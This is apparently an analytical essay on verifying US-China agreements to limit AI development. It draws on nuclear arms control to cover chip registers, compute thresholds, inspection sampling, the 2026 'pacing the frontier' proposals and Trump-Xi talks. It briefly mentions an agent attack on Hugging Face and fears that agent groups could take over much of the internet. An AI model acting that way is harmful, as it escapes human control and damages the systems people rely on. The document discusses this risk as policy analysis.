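Nuclear verification never made cheating impossible. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme alongside facilities that the IAEA was inspecting, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. American officials in the 1980s aimed only to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond before the cheater benefited.

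That standard would be much harder to meet for AI if, as Aschenbrenner warns, a few months of cheating could be decisive. People who expect AI to advance gradually can accept looser verification than those who expect a sudden jump.

### When rivals share safety technology

Countries can cooperate in some ways without inspectors, such as by sharing safety technology. Jeffrey Ding found, partly from the history of coded locks on nuclear weapons, that more complex safety technologies take more trust to share. In the early 1960s, American officials could explain the idea to Soviet counterparts in a speech or a conversation without revealing how a warhead worked. Engineers built later locks deep into the weapon, and the United States held back from sharing them with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001.

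AI safety methods also differ in how much sharing them reveals. A company can describe a test that catches models cheating without giving away the model. Helping a rival install monitoring throughout its training system would require engineers from both sides to discuss how that system works. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A government might therefore share tests readily and keep the best training methods to itself.

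### How a limit on AI could be checked

Panda and his co-author James McKeon, both nuclear policy specialists, complain that people who write about verifying AI agreements often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In arms control, rival states check each other's compliance. The distinction matters for AI because an American auditor might convince an American regulator that a company was obeying the rules, but would not necessarily convince Beijing.

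Any limit has to apply to something inspectors can count, and compute is the usual choice. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and ban undeclared runs above that size. This would give each country warning of the other's large runs, but both could keep building more powerful models as long as they gave notice.

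Checking would start with a register of advanced chips, in which governments could track each one from the factory to a data centre. Inspectors would compare the register with satellite images, power use and sales records to look for undeclared data centres. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records of how they used the chips, in a form that would show any tampering. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with the register and ask for a visit if they did not match. The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

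In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check what a chip had been used for. The chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later hand over the training record, and inspectors would pick a segment at random, rerun it on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the result matched the fingerprint. The inspectors would need access to some of the developer's data and code, probably in a secure room.

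Random inspections can detect a large violation by checking relatively few chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, and can always recognise one that was used in the run, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the run needs only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. Sampling the declared chips would not detect a run that used only undeclared ones.

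Giving inspectors access is the harder problem. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. Records of a training run might reveal how efficient a company's methods are, and an inspector who visits a data centre learns its layout, which would be useful for sabotage. If the parties restrict what inspectors see, they will be less certain that the others are complying.

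Daley worries most that AI makes each of these problems worsen the others. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot cheating, but would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. A government that noticed this would want to release less. The rival government's domestic opponents could then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification in 2023 for lessons about AI treaties, was more hopeful. He concluded that preparation could make the foreseeable problems no harder than those nuclear negotiators had managed. Engineers would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would need to set up a partial verification system early and give it the authority to close its gaps once they had the political will. His conclusion covers AI development that depends on thousands of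 specialised chips.

Panda and McKeon also recommend starting technical work before an agreement looks likely, although they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. The history of limits on nuclear testing supports their recommendation. In 1974 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1988 scientists from the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. The governments brought the treaty into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the tests.

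### Chips compared with fissile material

Horowitz and Kahn observe that advanced chips are AI's closest counterpart to plutonium and enriched uranium. The resemblance is only partial, but chips are also expensive, come from very few factories, and are needed in large numbers to train a leading model.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | For the IAEA, 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Tens of thousands of chips or more for a leading model, and fewer as methods improve |
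| How inspectors tell peaceful from dangerous use | Measuring the enrichment of uranium, for example | Examining records of what the chips computed |
| What a thief needs | The material and a way to build a weapon | A copy of the finished model, and far fewer chips than it took to train |

Physics fixes how much plutonium a given bomb design needs, so a safeguard set in 1970 still makes sense today. A limit on compute becomes outdated as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less. If they halved the compute needed every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years. To keep controlling the same ability, the parties would have to lower the limit every year, and each time more companies, universities and countries would be subject to it.

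The limit would also miss some improvements. SALT froze the number of missile launchers, but the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. If an agreement capped the size of a single training run, developers might use several smaller runs instead, or improve a finished model's results by giving it more time on each problem. The parties would have to count those uses of compute as well, so inspectors would have to examine more ordinary business activity.

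Copies of a finished model would be harder to account for than fissile material. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it invited inspectors to check its account in 1993. The inspectors could compare its production records with the amount of uranium it still had. No similar comparison would reveal a hidden copy of a model, because copying a model uses up no material. Inspectors might notice somebody running the copy at scale, but they could not prove that every copy was gone.

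Compute limits therefore suit an agreement about future models better than one about present models, and even then they would mainly buy time.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the technical means or institutions to slow the whole field. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment comparing AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

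Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and in September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. AI had been speeding up AI research markedly since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he now argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

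His plan has three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do so, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

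OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

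In November, Amodei (2026) proposed an American bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. US states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports both provisions. Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

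Evaluators inside companies would make it much harder for an American company to hide a breach from its competitors or its own government. They would do less to reassure China, which would have to trust people American companies had let in. An international agreement would need something closer to Daley's joint technical body.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments were already discussing something narrower. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, before his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No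 Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

At the summit, the two governments nonetheless agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The summit came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the idea that a close call can prompt cooperation. The timing does not prove this, because the two governments were also improving relations on trade and other matters.

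The channel resembles the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement, but the 1971 agreement was more precise because it named the kinds of event each side had to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Like the state reporting laws, the channel depends on companies noticing their own incidents.

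Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military operations that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. On the same day, he told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

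None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also hard to check, because an inspector examining a weapon could not tell whether its software would wait for a person's approval in a war. The dialogue may be more useful. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported before Shenzhen that the two sides would share methods for testing models, the simple kind of safety help that rivals have found easiest to give. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

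### A deal that China might accept

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal to slow AI development that keeps it permanently behind the United States. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and use the threat to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders think they have a 30 per cent chance of drawing level without a deal and a 10 per cent chance with one. If they care about drawing level, they will refuse. If American pressure cut their chance without a deal to 5 per cent, the same deal would be worth signing. A better offer would also work, such as one that let China partly catch up before both countries slowed down. Fear of losing control of AI could also persuade them, because they would then see a slower pace as protecting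 China too.

A threat of this kind works only if China believes the United States will relent once there is an agreement, and current policy gives China little reason to believe that. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Amodei wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". One argument for keeping the controls is that they may let American developers slow down safely. But a plan under which China accepts limits while the United States keeps both its lead and its restrictions is much like the timetable that Soviet leaders rejected in 1946.

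Using this leverage may also weaken it. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up sooner, the United States will have less to bargain with, and it will be harder to keep a complete register of the world's chips.

### Self-interest, enforcement and fairness

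Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not trust the industry to manage the remedy. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A limit on the rate of progress could protect the leading company. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published that May, had also argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself while trying to set a good example.

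These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they have little bearing on whether slowing down is wise. Self-interest is less likely to explain the employees' statement, because people at several competing companies signed it, including some companies that were behind in the race. Suspicions of self-interest would be easier to answer if governments set the limits and chose the evaluators.

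Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The White House accord is voluntary, so it depends on the companies' goodwill and concern for their reputations. When a government breaks an arms treaty, the usual penalty is that the other side leaves it. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia for years of breaking it. The threat to leave deters cheating only if others would notice before the cheater gained too much. Some strategists would threaten sabotage instead, but then a mistaken accusation could lead to an attack. Domestic laws could help expose many breaches earlier, because employees could report them, but this would work less well where the government itself wanted to cheat.

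Critics also ask who would make the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a group of democracies cannot govern it alone. The institute wants a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards. The nuclear precedent partly supports this objection. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory because it let five countries keep their weapons, and many of the treaty's members still complain that those five have been slow to disarm.

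A process open to every country would take years, and AI is advancing much faster. The United States and China have most of the world's compute, so they could begin with an agreement between themselves. But Daley points out that even a two-country agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a powerful model, more of those countries could build one on their own, and they would have little reason to respect limits they had no part in setting.
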